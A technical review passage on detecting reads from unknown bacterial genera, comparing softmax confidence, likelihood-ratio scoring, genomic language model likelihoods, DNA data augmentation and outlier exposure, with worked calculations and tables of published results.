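The best detector in the 2019 comparison, the likelihood ratio, had an FPR80 of 0.474. To see what that means in use, suppose a sample yields 10,000 bacterial reads and 7,000 of them come from genera the classifier never saw, the middle of the 60–80% range that Ren and colleagues cite. Accepting 80% of the 3,000 known reads lets through 2,400 of them. The same threshold accepts 47.4% of the unknown reads, or 3,318. The share of accepted reads that are unknown is

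$$\frac{3{,}318}{2{,}400 + 3{,}318} \approx 0.58$$

The share would be 70% with no detector and 66% with softmax confidence. Reducing it to 5% would require an FPR80 of about 0.018.

If the classifier's 81.6% accuracy holds for the 2,400 known reads, it labels about 1,960 of them correctly, so only around a third of all its labels would be correct. If the 3,318 unknown reads were spread evenly over the ten genera, each genus would gain more than 330 false reads, enough to exceed the Minnesota spinal-fluid test's threshold of 200.

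This calculation treats known reads as the positive class, although Ren and colleagues do not specify which class is positive. Bai and colleagues, who include the first author of the 2019 paper, also treat known reads as positive when evaluating their own detector. Alibi Detect, an open-source library that reimplements the likelihood ratio on this dataset, treats unknown reads as positive. Under that convention, 0.474 would be the share of known reads wrongly flagged when the detector catches 80% of unknown ones, and 47% of the accepted reads would be unknown, so the unknown share is roughly half either way.

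The assumption that 70% of reads are unknown matters more. Ren and colleagues support their range with three studies of bacteria that live in and on people, mainly in the gut, and Bai and colleagues cite a similar range more cautiously, as "up to" 60–80% in some environments. The figure also refers to bacteria unknown to science, while in the benchmark "unknown" means anything outside ten genera, far fewer than a clinical database covers. If only 2,000 of the 10,000 reads were unknown, the same detector would accept 6,400 known reads and 948 unknown ones, and the unknown share of accepted reads would fall to 13%.

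### Limits of the benchmark

TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, distributes test reads that include 600,000 unknown and 100,000 known ones. Ren and colleagues score detectors on equal numbers of each, but this ratio doesn't affect AUROC or FPR80, so both figures apply to other mixtures as just shown.

A more serious complaint is that Ren and colleagues tuned several of the detectors, including the likelihood ratio, on the 60 genera from 2011 to 2016. Bai and colleagues object that a laboratory normally has examples only of what it already knows, and that unfamiliar sequences could come from other bacteria, viruses or humans. Their own tests partly support the objection, because the likelihood ratio's best setting for viruses differed from its best setting for plasmids. On the bacteria, though, the problem looks small. Ren and colleagues also tuned their method on simulated unknowns,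 made by altering 10% of the letters in known reads, and arrived at the same settings. The softmax result is unaffected, since softmax confidence has no setting to tune on unknown genera.

Reads of 250 letters carry little information, and longer sequences are much easier. Software can often join overlapping reads into longer stretches called contigs. Bai and colleagues cut each contig into 250-letter pieces, scored the pieces and averaged the scores, which reduces the noise. Their detector's AUROC exceeded 0.9 on bacterial contigs of at least 1,000 letters. Short reads are still a fair test, because joining works only when there are enough reads to overlap. At 250 letters each, the 475 *Leptospira* reads that explained the boy's brain infection would total about 119,000 letters, from a genome of several million. When an infection leaves as few reads as his did, short reads may be all that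 a laboratory has.

In other respects the benchmark is probably too easy. Ren and colleagues cut their reads from finished genomes without adding sequencing errors. They chose the most common genera with the most data, so rare organisms are missing. A new species within a known genus counts as known, although doctors may need to tell it apart from its relatives. The benchmark also has only ten classes, compared with 1,774 genera in Liland and colleagues' *microclass*. With that many classes, a new bacterium would more often have a close relative that the classifier could mistake it for. But it might also have several, which could make it easier to detect, judging by *Leclercia*, so the effect on softmax confidence is hard to predict.

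Some reads may be impossible to classify as known or unknown, because bacteria of different genera can share stretches of DNA, and no detector could tell which genus such a stretch came from. Ren and colleagues considered this sharing rare and ignored it. Without measuring how common it is, nobody can say how far below 1 the best achievable AUROC lies.

### Newer tests

The test sets from Bai and colleagues fix some of these faults. They add newer bacterial genomes, viruses from six known and 20 unknown families, and plasmids from six known and 20 unknown genera. Bai and colleagues removed near-duplicate sequences from the virus and plasmid sets, since these could make a test look easier than it is. However, these two sets have even fewer known classes than before.

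*The Naïve Bayes Classifier++ as an Out-of-Distribution Detector of Novel Taxa*, a preprint from October 2025, tests the detection of novel taxa at several levels of the taxonomic tree. The experiments remove groups of organisms from the reference database and then check whether the classifier's log-likelihoods for their reads are lower. The classifier counts short words of DNA, and its performance depended heavily on word length. Results released with the code, in key-r-code's *NBC++ for Out-of-Distribution Detection of Novel Taxa*, give an area under the curve of 0.5–0.6 for three-letter words and above 0.85 for 15-letter words.

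The same release reports a trial on a real human gut sample. With the smaller of two databases, NBC++ labeled 98% of the reads as known, while Kraken2, the program in the Minnesota pipeline, classified only 9%. With the larger database, the figures were 93% and 82%. The two programs are unlikely to both be right with the smaller database, but the trial cannot settle which is closer because nobody knows the true origin of each read. Benchmarks made of reads cut from identified genomes are less realistic, but they remain useful because the origin of each read is known.

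Other recent tests are easier. *METAGENE-1* (2025) introduces a large model trained on DNA from wastewater and reports that it clearly separates such DNA from human, mouse and random sequences, even at 100 letters. Human and mouse DNA are far-OOD for this model, so the result is weak evidence about new bacteria. The familiar sequences also came from the model's pretraining data, so it may have scored them as familiar partly because it was trained on them. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026) takes models trained to predict where proteins bind human RNA and applies them to the genomes of eight coronaviruses that infect people. Every uncertainty method tested gave higher uncertainty on the viruses. The study states that viral sequences are its positive class, so readers avoid the guesswork over FPR80.

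## Scoring inputs by their likelihood

Softmax only compares the known classes with one another, so it cannot show that a read fits none of them. A generative model instead estimates *p*(*x*), the probability of the read itself, and a detector can flag any read whose probability, or likelihood, is low. This approach doesn't require class labels and dates back to at least 1994.

### One letter at a time

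An autoregressive model works through a read from left to right. At each position it takes the letters so far and outputs four probabilities, one each for A, C, G and T coming next. Multiplying the probabilities of the letters that actually come next gives the probability of the whole read. The product is tiny, so researchers add logarithms instead:

$$\log p(x) = \sum_{d=1}^{D} \log p(x_d \mid x_1, \dots, x_{d-1})$$

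Here *D* is the length of the read. An untrained model that gave every letter a probability of 0.25 would score every 250-letter read at −347 (using natural logarithms). Training raises the scores of the training reads. Because the probabilities of all possible reads must sum to one, this lowers the total probability of the other reads. A read from an unfamiliar organism should therefore get a low score.

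Ren and colleagues tested likelihood scoring on their bacteria benchmark with an LSTM, a network that carries a running summary of the letters it has processed. The LSTM had learned something about bacterial DNA, since it predicted the next letter correctly 45% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But its likelihood separated known from new genera with an AUROC of only 0.626, slightly worse than the softmax confidence of an ordinary classifier (0.634). Combining five such models, with a penalty where they disagreed, gave 0.628, so bad luck in training doesn't explain the poor result.

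### GC content drowns the signal

The likelihood depended heavily on GC content, which ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria. For example, suppose a model gives G and C a probability of 0.3 each and A and T 0.2 each, regardless of the preceding letters. A ten-letter sequence containing only G and C has a log-likelihood of 10 × ln 0.3 = −12.0, while one with five letters that are G or C and five that are A or T has a log-likelihood of −14.1. The first sequence gets the higher likelihood whichever organism it came from.

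The effect grows with read length. A 250-letter read with 60% GC content has 50 more G or C letters than one with 40%. Each adds ln(0.3/0.2) = 0.41 more to the score than an A or T would, so the scores differ by 20. If a better model gave each letter of a ten-letter pattern typical of *Salmonella* a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.25, the read's score would rise by only 13. A GC-rich read from a new genus can therefore outscore a *Salmonella* read that contains a pattern the model has learned.

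### Subtracting the background

Ren and colleagues respond by dividing each read into two parts. The background part, $x_B$, follows the general composition of the DNA, and the semantic part, $x_S$, consists of patterns specific to the known bacteria. They assume, for simplicity, that the two parts arise independently:

$$p(x) = p(x_B)\,p(x_S)$$

Nobody can tell which letters belong to which part. The method gets around this with a second model, $p_0$, that has learned the background but not the specific patterns. The score is the log of the likelihood ratio, the difference between the two log-likelihoods:

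$$\text{LLR}(x) = \log \frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)} = \log \frac{p(x_B)}{p_0(x_B)} + \log \frac{p(x_S)}{p_0(x_S)}$$

If both models describe the background equally well, the first term is close to zero. If the main model also gives the known patterns a higher probability than the background model does, the second term is large for reads that contain these patterns. A read without these patterns scores near zero, so the detector flags it.

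The toy model illustrates the cancellation. Take a 20-letter read from a known genus, with ten background letters that are all A or T, followed by a ten-letter pattern, half G/C, that the main model has learned. The main model gives each letter of the pattern a probability of 0.4, so the read scores −16.1 − 9.2 = −25.3. A read of 20 G/C letters from an unknown genus scores −24.1, so plain likelihood ranks the unknown read as more familiar. The background model gives every G or C a probability of 0.3 and every A or T a probability of 0.2, so it scores the known read −30.2 and the unknown read −24.1. Subtracting these background scores leaves 4.9 for the known read and 0 for the unknown one, which correctly ranks the known read as more familiar.

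Real genomes do not fully fit the assumptions. The genes of a GC-rich bacterium tend to be GC-rich too, so the background and the specific patterns are not fully independent.

### Training a deliberately blunt model

The background model learns from damaged copies of the training data. The whole procedure has four steps:

1. Train the main model on reads from the known genera.
2. Copy those reads, pick each position with a probability of 10–20%, and replace the letters there with random ones.
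3. Train a second network of the same design on the mutated copies.
4. For each new read, subtract the second network's log-likelihood from the first's, and flag the read if the result is low.

The mutation rate has to be high enough to destroy specific patterns but low enough to preserve the overall composition. At a rate of 1%, a ten-letter pattern survives intact in 90% of copies (0.99¹⁰), so the second network learns it too, and the subtraction removes the signal along with the background. At 20%, the pattern survives in 11% of copies. On the tuning data, AUROC was 0.551 at the 1% rate and 0.763 at the 20% rate.

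Random mutation also moves GC content towards 50%, so at a mutation rate of 20%, a genome with 70% GC ends up near 65%. The two models therefore can't assign exactly the same likelihood to the background, although Ren and colleagues found that the ratio hardly depended on GC content in their bacterial data.

They also tried weight regularisation, a penalty on large weights that stops a network from learning fine detail. With the best penalty, the mutation rate hardly mattered, as AUROC on the tuning data was 0.768 at a rate of 1% and 0.775 at 10%. So the mutations don't seem essential, as long as something keeps the background model from learning the specific patterns.

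The final test gave the following AUROCs for bacteria, with two image tests from the same study for contrast.

| Score | New bacterial genera | Handwritten digits, after training on clothing | House numbers, after training on animals and vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.626 | 0.089 | 0.095 |
| Ratio, mutations only | 0.732 | 0.973 | 0.931 |
| Ratio, mutations and regularisation | 0.755 | 0.994 | 0.930 |

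The correction improved the results far more for images than for DNA because the two problems differ. For images, an AUROC of 0.089 means that the likelihood was almost always wrong in the same direction. Digits have more black background than pictures of clothing, and black pixels are easy to predict. The share of black pixels correlated with the likelihood at 0.85, and removing this consistent bias fixed nearly all the errors. In DNA, the bias acts more like noise because new bacteria can have a higher or lower GC content than the known ones. Removing it still leaves the problem that the new genera are related to the known ones.

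### One model for each class

In MLR-OOD, Bai and colleagues replace both halves of the ratio. They train a separate LSTM for each known class and keep the highest of the resulting log-likelihoods. From this they subtract the read's log-likelihood under a Markov chain, a simple model in which each letter depends only on the previous *r* letters. They fit the chain to the read itself by counting words:

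$$S(x) = \max_k \log p_k(x) - \sum_w N_w \log \frac{N_w}{N_{w^-}}$$

Here *w* runs over all words of *r* + 1 letters, $N_w$ is the number of times *w* occurs in the read, and $w^-$ is *w* without its last letter. If *r* is 0, the chain uses only the letter frequencies. An eight-letter sequence with four Gs and four Cs then gets 8 × ln(1/2) = −5.5, and one with two of each letter gets −11.1. Subtracting these values raises the first sequence's score less, which offsets the high likelihood that simple sequences tend to get from any model. The method sets *r* from the test reads using a standard statistical criterion, so it needs no tuned mutation rate or penalty and no examples of unknown organisms.

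On bacteria, MLR-OOD beat the original ratio at every sequence length from 250 to 5,000 letters, on the original test set and on newer genomes. Most of the gain came from the separate class models, which beat the original ratio by a wide margin even without the Markov correction.

It's odd that separate models help so much. The training data contain equal numbers of reads from ten genera, so a perfect model of the pooled data would give each read the average of its probabilities under the ten genera. That average is at least a tenth of the highest probability, so its logarithm is at most ln 10, or 2.3, lower. The GC effect in the toy model was much larger, at 20. The gain therefore probably comes from a better fit, since ten networks have ten times the parameters of one and get ten times the training.

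This makes the method slow to train. Training on 250-letter reads took about 105 hours on a data-centre graphics processor. If that figure is for one class, training would take about 1,050 hours for ten genera and about 21 years on a single processor for the 1,774 genera in Liland and colleagues' *microclass*.

Viruses and plasmids were harder. MLR-OOD still beat the original ratio on both, but its accuracy on viruses remained low. Its accuracy on plasmids was low for short sequences and rose quickly beyond 1,000 letters. Bai and colleagues suggest that the viral models had too little training data, because viral genomes are short and mutate fast. The viral dataset had 1,295 genomes, about a ninth as many as the bacterial benchmark. The Markov correction added almost nothing on plasmids and slightly reduced accuracy on viruses, where the class models' scores already varied little with GC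 content.

In these tests, the original ratio's scores tended to rise with GC content for plasmids and fall with it for viruses, so the assumption that both models describe the background equally well seems to have failed.

Longer sequences such as contigs sometimes mix DNA from two organisms, and MLR-OOD gives these hybrids intermediate scores. A contig that is half from a known pathogen and half from a new organism could therefore fall on either side of the threshold.

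### Why a perfect model could still fail

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that larger networks and more data would not make plain likelihood a reliable way to detect out-of-distribution inputs, at least for continuous measurements.

For a continuous measurement such as gene expression, a model outputs a density, which is probability per unit of scale, so its value depends on the scale. Suppose a perfect model of a gene's expression gives a density of 0.10 for a patient at level 1 and 0.005 for a patient at level 100. The second patient looks 20 times more unusual. Many laboratories would analyse the logarithm of expression instead, and switching to natural logarithms multiplies the density at level *x* by *x*. The densities for the same two patients become 0.10 and 0.50, so the first now looks five times more unusual.

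Le Lan and Dinh prove that reversibly re-encoding the data can change the ranking almost arbitrarily. For practically any set of scores, some such re-encoding makes the densities equal to those scores. With two or more measurements per input, a re-encoding can even swap the densities of a normal and an anomalous case without changing the overall distribution. They conclude that identifying anomalies by density requires an assumption about the encoding or the anomalies.

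Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that nobody designs an encoding to make a detector fail. A sensible scale may also reflect real knowledge of the subject, but they object that researchers rarely justify the scale they use, even though the result depends on it.

The objection applies directly to expression levels and methylation profiles, but not to reads, because a sequence of letters has an actual probability, which a reversible re-encoding leaves unchanged. But Le Lan and Dinh note a related problem with discrete data, where the most probable outputs can be atypical. If the toy model described the known bacteria perfectly, the most probable ten-letter sequences would be those made only of G and C, yet only 0.6% of sequences (0.6¹⁰) would be of this kind. A 250-letter read made only of G and C would almost never occur, but a likelihood threshold would still accept it because no read of that length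 would have a higher likelihood.

A typicality test flags reads whose likelihood is unusually high or unusually low. It would flag the 250-letter run of Gs and Cs, but not reads from a new genus with ordinary GC content.

Likelihood ratios fare better because changing the scale multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels. But someone has to choose the background distribution, and Le Lan and Dinh describe this choice as a guess about what the anomalies look like. They also cite a related result that no test can beat chance at detecting outliers whose distribution could be anything.

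The bacterial ratio is based on the assumption that unknown organisms resemble randomly mutated copies of known ones. It measures whether a read fits the known bacteria better than it fits those copies. This comparison removes much of the GC effect, but a better fit to the known bacteria doesn't establish that the read belongs to a known genus. *Leclercia* reads, for example, probably score as familiar because the genus shares so many patterns with *Escherichia* and *Salmonella*.

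### Likelihoods from genomic language models

Genomic language models are networks pretrained on large collections of DNA to predict hidden or upcoming pieces of sequence. Many are far larger than the 2019 LSTM, but their likelihoods can still correlate with base composition. In *The Mechanistic Invariance Test*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) created artificial bacterial promoters, the short stretches of DNA where copying a gene into RNA begins. They varied the share of A and T from 30% to 80% while keeping the working elements in place. The correlation between this share and log-likelihood was 0.78 for HyenaDNA, 0.87 for Caduceus and 0.96 for Evo2-1B, the largest of the three at a billion parameters.

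These models favour A and T, the opposite of the LSTM's bias. Cheng and Zhang think this is partly because HyenaDNA was trained on the human genome, which has a GC content of only about 41%. Raising the share of A and T from 30% to 80% changed HyenaDNA's score by 21, while moving one of the working elements to a position where it has no effect changed the score by less than 0.5.

This is a small preprint on artificial sequences, and it doesn't test whether the models can recognise new organisms. HyenaDNA's scores also dipped between 30% and 40% before rising. Still, a detector built on these likelihoods would probably need some correction for composition.

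Likelihood did better in *Evaluating DNA function understanding in genomic language models using evolutionarily implausible sequences* (Jiang, Liu and Wang, 2025), which tested twelve models on synthetic genes that work in living cells but have little precedent in nature. Genes with random promoters got lower likelihoods than those with natural ones, as one would want from a measure of novelty. Jiang and colleagues then rearranged the parts of each gene so that it could no longer work, and checked whether its likelihood fell. It fell less reliably when the original gene already had a low likelihood. On one set of *E. coli* genes, the likelihood given by a model called NT-2.5B-MS almost never fell when the original scored below −27, but fell more than 80% of the time when the original scored above −22.

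Low likelihood was therefore a useful warning that a model's predictions were unreliable. But random promoters are far-OOD, and a new relative of a known pathogen would look much more natural.

A model can also assign high likelihood to DNA that was not in its training data. *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026) examines DNA that a model generated itself and compares the perplexity of stretches that reproduce training data with that of the rest. Perplexity is 1 when a model gives every correct letter a probability of 1, and 4 when it gives all four letters equal probability. The median was 1.079 for the reproduced stretches and 1.008 for the others, so the model assigned slightly higher probability to the DNA it had not memorised. This is weak evidence about detection because model-generated DNA is a poor substitute for a patient's sample. A better test would match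 new and known organisms by GC content and check whether the likelihood still separates them.

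## Data augmentation and why it is hard for DNA

Likelihood methods add a second model to judge whether a read is unusual. Data augmentation instead adds altered copies of the training examples to the classifier's own training data. Developers must know how each alteration affects the label. A slightly rotated photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so the label stays the same. Adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning, so the label may have to change.

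Liu and colleagues explain that data augmentation helps with uncertainty by changing how far apart inputs are inside the network. A network converts each input into a list of numbers, its features, and bases its answer on them. Training on rotated copies pushes the network to give a photograph and its rotated version nearly the same features, while training on sentences with and without "not" pushes their features apart. The distance between two inputs' features then better reflects the differences that matter, so an input that is unlike the training data is more likely to have features far from those of the training data.

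The effect of augmentation is reliable only near the training data, because every altered copy differs only slightly from a real example. Spectral normalization, which limits how much a network can stretch or squeeze the distances between inputs, applies to all inputs, but it can't distinguish changes that matter from those that don't.

### Gains on photographs

AugMix augments images by applying random chains of simple operations, such as rotations and contrast changes, to a photograph and blending the results. Liu and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and on CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs in 100 other classes. Each collection also served as the near-OOD test for networks trained on the other. The corrupted photographs in the table are familiar ones with added noise, blur and similar damage.

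| Measure | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | CIFAR-10, AugMix | CIFAR-100, ordinary training | CIFAR-100, AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on corrupted photographs | 79.0% | 87.5% | 55.0% | 66.4% |
| Calibration error (ECE) on corrupted photographs | 0.153 | 0.035 | 0.258 | 0.131 |
| AUROC against the other collection | 0.893 | 0.923 | 0.795 | 0.798 |

AugMix greatly improved accuracy and calibration on corrupted photographs in both collections. It helped the network trained on CIFAR-10 detect new classes but made almost no difference to the one trained on CIFAR-100. As Liu and colleagues point out, corrupted photographs resemble the altered copies the network trained on, whereas a new class need not. Even where good augmentations exist, they protect more reliably against covariate shift than against semantic shift.

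### One letter in the beta-globin gene

Cells read a gene's letters in groups of three, called codons, and most codons specify one amino acid, a building block of a protein. The beta-globin gene encodes part of the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. A codon near its start, GAG, specifies glutamic acid. Changing the A to T gives GTG, which specifies valine, and people who inherit this change in both copies of the gene have sickle cell disease. Of the nine possible single-letter changes to GAG, only changing the last G to A leaves the protein the same, because the resulting codon, GAA, also specifies glutamic acid.

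Liu and colleagues describe such mismatches with a ratio, the meaningful difference between two inputs divided by their surface difference. Both altered genes differ from the original by one letter, but the ratio is large for the first and about zero for the second. The ratio is reliably low for small rotations and similar alterations of photographs, but for DNA it can change from one letter to the next.

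How a model should treat a change also depends on the task. A program that identifies species should ignore both changes, because the DNA is human either way, while a variant classifier has to tell them apart. A single changed letter in the *E. coli* gene *gyrA* can make the bacterium less susceptible to ciprofloxacin, so a randomly mutated copy of that gene can safely keep the label "*E. coli*", but the label "susceptible" may no longer be true.

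Anyone can see that a rotated photo of a dog still shows a dog, but finding out what a new mutation does may take a laboratory experiment. Liu and colleagues give genomics as an example of a field where good augmentations are hard to obtain.

### What each alteration assumes

| Alteration | Assumption | Case where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse complement, the same stretch read from the opposite strand | The strand doesn't matter | RNA that exists as a single strand |
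| Small shift of the window along the genome | The exact starting point doesn't matter | A shift that moves the decisive site out of the window |
| Random mutation | No single letter decides the label | Sickle cell disease |
| Insertion or deletion | The spacing between patterns doesn't matter | A gene, where one extra letter regroups all the later codons |
| Inversion or translocation, which flips or reorders segments | The direction and order of patterns don't matter | A gene, where either change can scramble the protein |
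| Replacement with the matching stretch from a related species | The stretch has kept its function since the species diverged | A species classifier, for which the relative is a different class |

Reverse complements and small random shifts are the safest augmentations for DNA. DNA has two strands that run in opposite directions, with A always paired with T and C with G, so GATTC on one strand is GAATC, its reverse complement, on the other. *EvoAug-TF*, a paper on augmentation software, describes these two augmentations as the only available alterations of DNA that preserve the label.

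Taking a read's reverse complement and shifting its start position are both valid augmentations for a classifier that identifies bacteria from reads, because a sequencer can read either strand and start almost anywhere. They probably add little, though. Ren and colleagues' training reads already come from many positions in each genome. A reverse complement has the same GC content as the original, so adding it to the training data can't make a network rely less on GC content.

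### Breaking sequences and then repairing the network

Lee, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *EvoAug*, go further by imitating the ways genomes change in evolution. Their software applies mutations, insertions, deletions and translocations, as well as reverse complements and numerical noise. Many of these alterations could disrupt the patterns that determine the label, so training has two stages:

1. Train the network on randomly altered sequences, each with the label of the original. The altered copies are new in every round of training.
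2. Train it for five more rounds on the unaltered sequences, at a tenth of the initial learning rate, to correct false lessons from the first stage.

Lee and colleagues tested this on regulatory DNA, which controls when genes are active. One network predicted which stretches of human DNA are open to proteins in 161 types of cell and tissue. The best mutation rate for this network was 15% of letters, which leaves a ten-letter pattern intact in only about 20% of copies (0.85¹⁰). Ren and colleagues used similar rates to destroy such patterns for their background model.

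The method still improved predictions, often even before the second stage. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that regulatory DNA tolerates a lot of change. But tolerance varies. A second network predicted how strongly pieces of fruit-fly DNA activate genes. Its best mutation rate was 5%, and neither mutation nor reverse complement alone improved its results. In tests of where proteins bind DNA, the gains over ordinary training were larger with less training data.

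Lee and colleagues also used the human network to predict the effects of single-letter changes in 15 regulatory stretches of DNA where laboratories had measured those effects. After the first stage, networks trained with random mutations predicted poorly because they had learned to largely ignore individual letters, which would be dangerous in a variant classifier. The second stage corrected this, and the networks then predicted better than ordinarily trained ones.

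The correction can only use the training data, which by definition don't represent OOD inputs. For those inputs, the network might still wrongly treat small changes as harmless. Testing this would require running the finished network on unfamiliar sequences and checking its confidence.

### Borrowing sequences from related species

Random changes are made without regard to a sequence's function. Natural selection tends to remove harmful changes, so the versions of a sequence found in related species are more likely to have kept its function. In *Improving the performance of supervised deep learning for regulatory genomics*, Duncan, Mitchell and Moses (2024) replaced each training sequence with the matching sequence from a randomly chosen related species, kept the original label, and finished with a few rounds of training on the original sequences.

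Augmentation with sequences from 136 other species of fruit fly raised the correlation between predicted and measured activity from 0.661 to 0.689 for one group of regulatory sequences and from 0.741 to 0.779 for another. With sequences from 42 other mammals, the average AUPRC for predicting open DNA in human cells rose from 0.536 to 0.575. The largest gain was on a yeast dataset with only 198 positive examples, where AUPRC rose from 0.104 to 0.448. Without augmentation, the yeast network had barely outperformed one trained on scrambled labels, which scored 0.043. Duncan and colleagues left out reverse complements for the yeast network because it predicted which RNA molecules a protein binds, and RNA is single-stranded.

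Adding sequences from just one related species improved performance, but for the first group of fruit-fly sequences, performance began to fall after about ten species. Duncan and colleagues suspect that distant relatives contribute sequences whose function has changed. They suggest starting with ten close relatives.

Neither they nor Lee and colleagues tested OOD detection. Their gains are evidence of better predictions, but it is unclear whether the networks also became better at recognising unfamiliar inputs. Both methods could easily make detection worse for a species classifier. For example, *Leclercia*, one of the new genera in the bacteria benchmark, is among the closest relatives of *Escherichia*. Labelling its sequences "*Escherichia*" would train the classifier to make the mistake that a detector should catch.

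Random mutation carries a milder form of the same risk. Ren and colleagues cite estimates that bacteria are on average 96.4% identical within a genus and 90.1% identical within a family, the next broader group. By that measure, a copy with 10% of its letters changed differs from the original about as much as a different genus in the same family does. A classifier trained to accept such copies might also accept reads from the other genus. The risk may be small because evolution doesn't change letters at random, but researchers should test a species classifier for it before using this kind of augmentation.

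### Imitating the sequencer

Other augmentations require no assumptions about biology because they imitate only flaws in the measurement. Sequencers misread letters, skip them or insert extra ones, but these errors don't change which organism the DNA came from. Developers can measure how often a machine makes each kind of error by sequencing DNA whose sequence they already know. Developers of methylation classifiers for tumours can similarly hide some sites during training, since some laboratory methods measure only part of the methylation profile.

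Du, Shang and Sun (2021), in *Improving protein domain classification for third-generation sequencing reads using deep learning*, apply this to the long, error-prone reads that some sequencing machines produce. Their program, ProDOMA, assigns reads to 86 groups of genes for G protein-coupled receptors, a large family of proteins involved in functions such as sight and smell. Missing or extra letters are a particular problem because they change how the letters after them are grouped into codons. Du and colleagues trained the network on simulated reads with realistic errors. On test reads with a 10% error rate, it was more accurate than the same network trained only on error-free reads.

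Another neural network, trained on correct protein sequences, labelled only 25% of the simulated reads correctly, compared with 87% for ProDOMA. The two also encode their inputs differently, so training on simulated errors doesn't account for the whole gap. The simulated errors don't have to match the real ones exactly. Du and colleagues simulated errors from one manufacturer's machines (PacBio), and ProDOMA found receptor genes about equally often in real reads from another manufacturer's (Oxford Nanopore).

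This kind of augmentation deals with covariate shift. It should help a laboratory that changes sequencers, and it might reduce a detector's false alarms on noisy reads of familiar bacteria. It doesn't provide any information about species missing from the network's training data.

Shifts between studies are harder to imitate, because a whole profile, such as a list of gene expression counts, can change in many ways at once. *Generalizing predictions to unseen sequencing profiles via deep generative models* trains several generative networks on existing profiles and adds their artificial profiles to the training data. This method requires no advance knowledge of the next dataset, but the artificial variations may not match those of the next laboratory. The benefit was stable for neural networks and support vector machines, an older type of classifier, but not for random forests, which combine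 many decision trees.

### Mutated reads as examples of the unknown

Developers can also use altered reads as examples of out-of-distribution input instead of keeping their original label. Ren and colleagues tried this in three separate ways on their bacteria benchmark. They trained a separate network to distinguish real reads from mutated ones, gave the classifier an eleventh class for mutated reads, and trained the classifier to assign equal probability to all ten genera for any mutated read.

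The table compares the resulting AUROCs with those of ordinary softmax confidence and the likelihood ratio. In the image test, networks trained on pictures of clothing must detect handwritten digits.

| Use of altered inputs | New bacterial genera | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|
| None (softmax confidence) | 0.634 | 0.734 |
| Separate network for real and altered inputs | 0.635 | 0.455 |
| Extra class for altered inputs | 0.652 | 0.877 |
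| Equal probabilities for altered inputs | 0.669 | 0.904 |
| Training a background model (likelihood ratio) | 0.755 | 0.994 |

On bacteria, the first approach brought no improvement and the other two brought little. A badly chosen mutation rate probably doesn't explain this, because Ren and colleagues tried rates up to 50% and picked the best one using the 60 genera reserved for tuning. They suggest that a network trained to recognise altered inputs may learn features that identify the alterations but don't help it detect real OOD inputs.

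For DNA, broken genes would be one such feature. Three codons, called stop codons, mark the end of a gene. The other 61 can undergo 549 different single-letter changes, of which 23 (about 4%) create a stop codon. Changing 10% of the letters in a 250-letter read from inside a gene makes 25 changes, so if all changes are equally likely, the chance of at least one premature stop is roughly

$$1 - (1 - 23/549)^{25} \approx 0.66$$

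A real read from a new genus would rarely contain a gene-breaking mutation, because natural selection removes most bacteria with broken genes. A network could therefore learn to detect many mutated reads by their damage and still be unable to recognise an intact gene from an unknown bacterium. It is unknown whether the networks in this test used this clue.

Mutated reads differ from real unknown reads in other ways. Their GC content drifts towards 50%, and they are still altered copies of known sequences, while a read from a new genus may contain long patterns of its own. The 10% rate is based on identity estimates from a study of the 16S gene, which changes slowly. Most other genes probably differ more between genera, so a mutated read may be closer to the training data than many real unknown reads are.

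The mutation rate is also hard to choose. If it is low, the mutated read looks like a familiar bacterium with sequencing errors, and training the classifier to treat it as unknown makes the classifier less confident on reads it could label correctly. Liland and colleagues' classifier, for example, could usually still identify the genus of a corrupted read. If the rate is high, the read resembles no natural sequence and is so easy to reject that the network learns little from it.

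*EvoAug* keeps the label of a mutated read, while these three methods treat the same kind of read as unknown. The likelihood ratio, which did best of the five, does not require this choice because its background model needs no labels.

### Real sequences as examples of the unknown

Outlier exposure replaces made-up examples with real ones. Du and colleagues borrowed the technique from image recognition so that ProDOMA could reject reads that contain none of its 86 groups of receptor genes. For each training step, the loss combines the usual loss $L$ on a known read with a penalty on an outlier:

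$$\text{total loss} = L + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log \frac{1/K}{p_k}$$

Here *K* is the number of classes, $p_k$ is the probability that the network gives the outlier for class *k*, and λ is the penalty's weight, which is 0.5 in ProDOMA. The penalty is zero when all the probabilities are equal. It is about 1.9 before weighting when a three-class network gives an outlier the probabilities 0.976, 0.018 and 0.007, as in the earlier softmax example. Training therefore pushes the network towards even probabilities on outliers. Ren and colleagues' third method has the same aim but uses mutated reads as the outliers.

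Du and colleagues made 800,000 outliers by simulating reads from the human genome and keeping those that matched none of the receptor genes. In a test on known and irrelevant reads, the overlap between the two groups' softmax confidences fell from 26.1% to 22.0%. The gain is modest, and it meant rejecting some reads that do contain receptor genes.

They then compared the full program with HMMER, a standard tool that matches sequences to statistical profiles of gene families, on real human reads. ProDOMA found 45–47% of the receptor reads from PacBio machines, while HMMER found 14–15%. For receptor reads from Oxford Nanopore machines, ProDOMA found 46–49% and HMMER found 39–40%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of outlier exposure, because the two programs differ in almost everything else.

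ProDOMA's precision figures should be treated with caution. On the PacBio reads, its reported precision was 98.4% when half of the reads came from receptor genes and 98.7% when only 1% did. Precision should normally fall when the target becomes rare. If the program had accepted the same share of irrelevant reads in both tests, its precision would have dropped to about 38%. Du and colleagues attribute the steady results to how robustly the program removes irrelevant reads, but that alone wouldn't keep precision constant. HMMER's precision was just as steady, which suggests that the cause is how the study built or scored the test.

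Choosing outliers was also unusually easy for ProDOMA, because the irrelevant reads came from the human genome in both training and testing. Du and colleagues deliberately made the two sets similar, which is sensible when a laboratory knows what its irrelevant reads will be. A laboratory looking for undiscovered bacteria doesn't know this, so its classifier may learn to reject only inputs that resemble the chosen outliers, as Li and colleagues' image network did.

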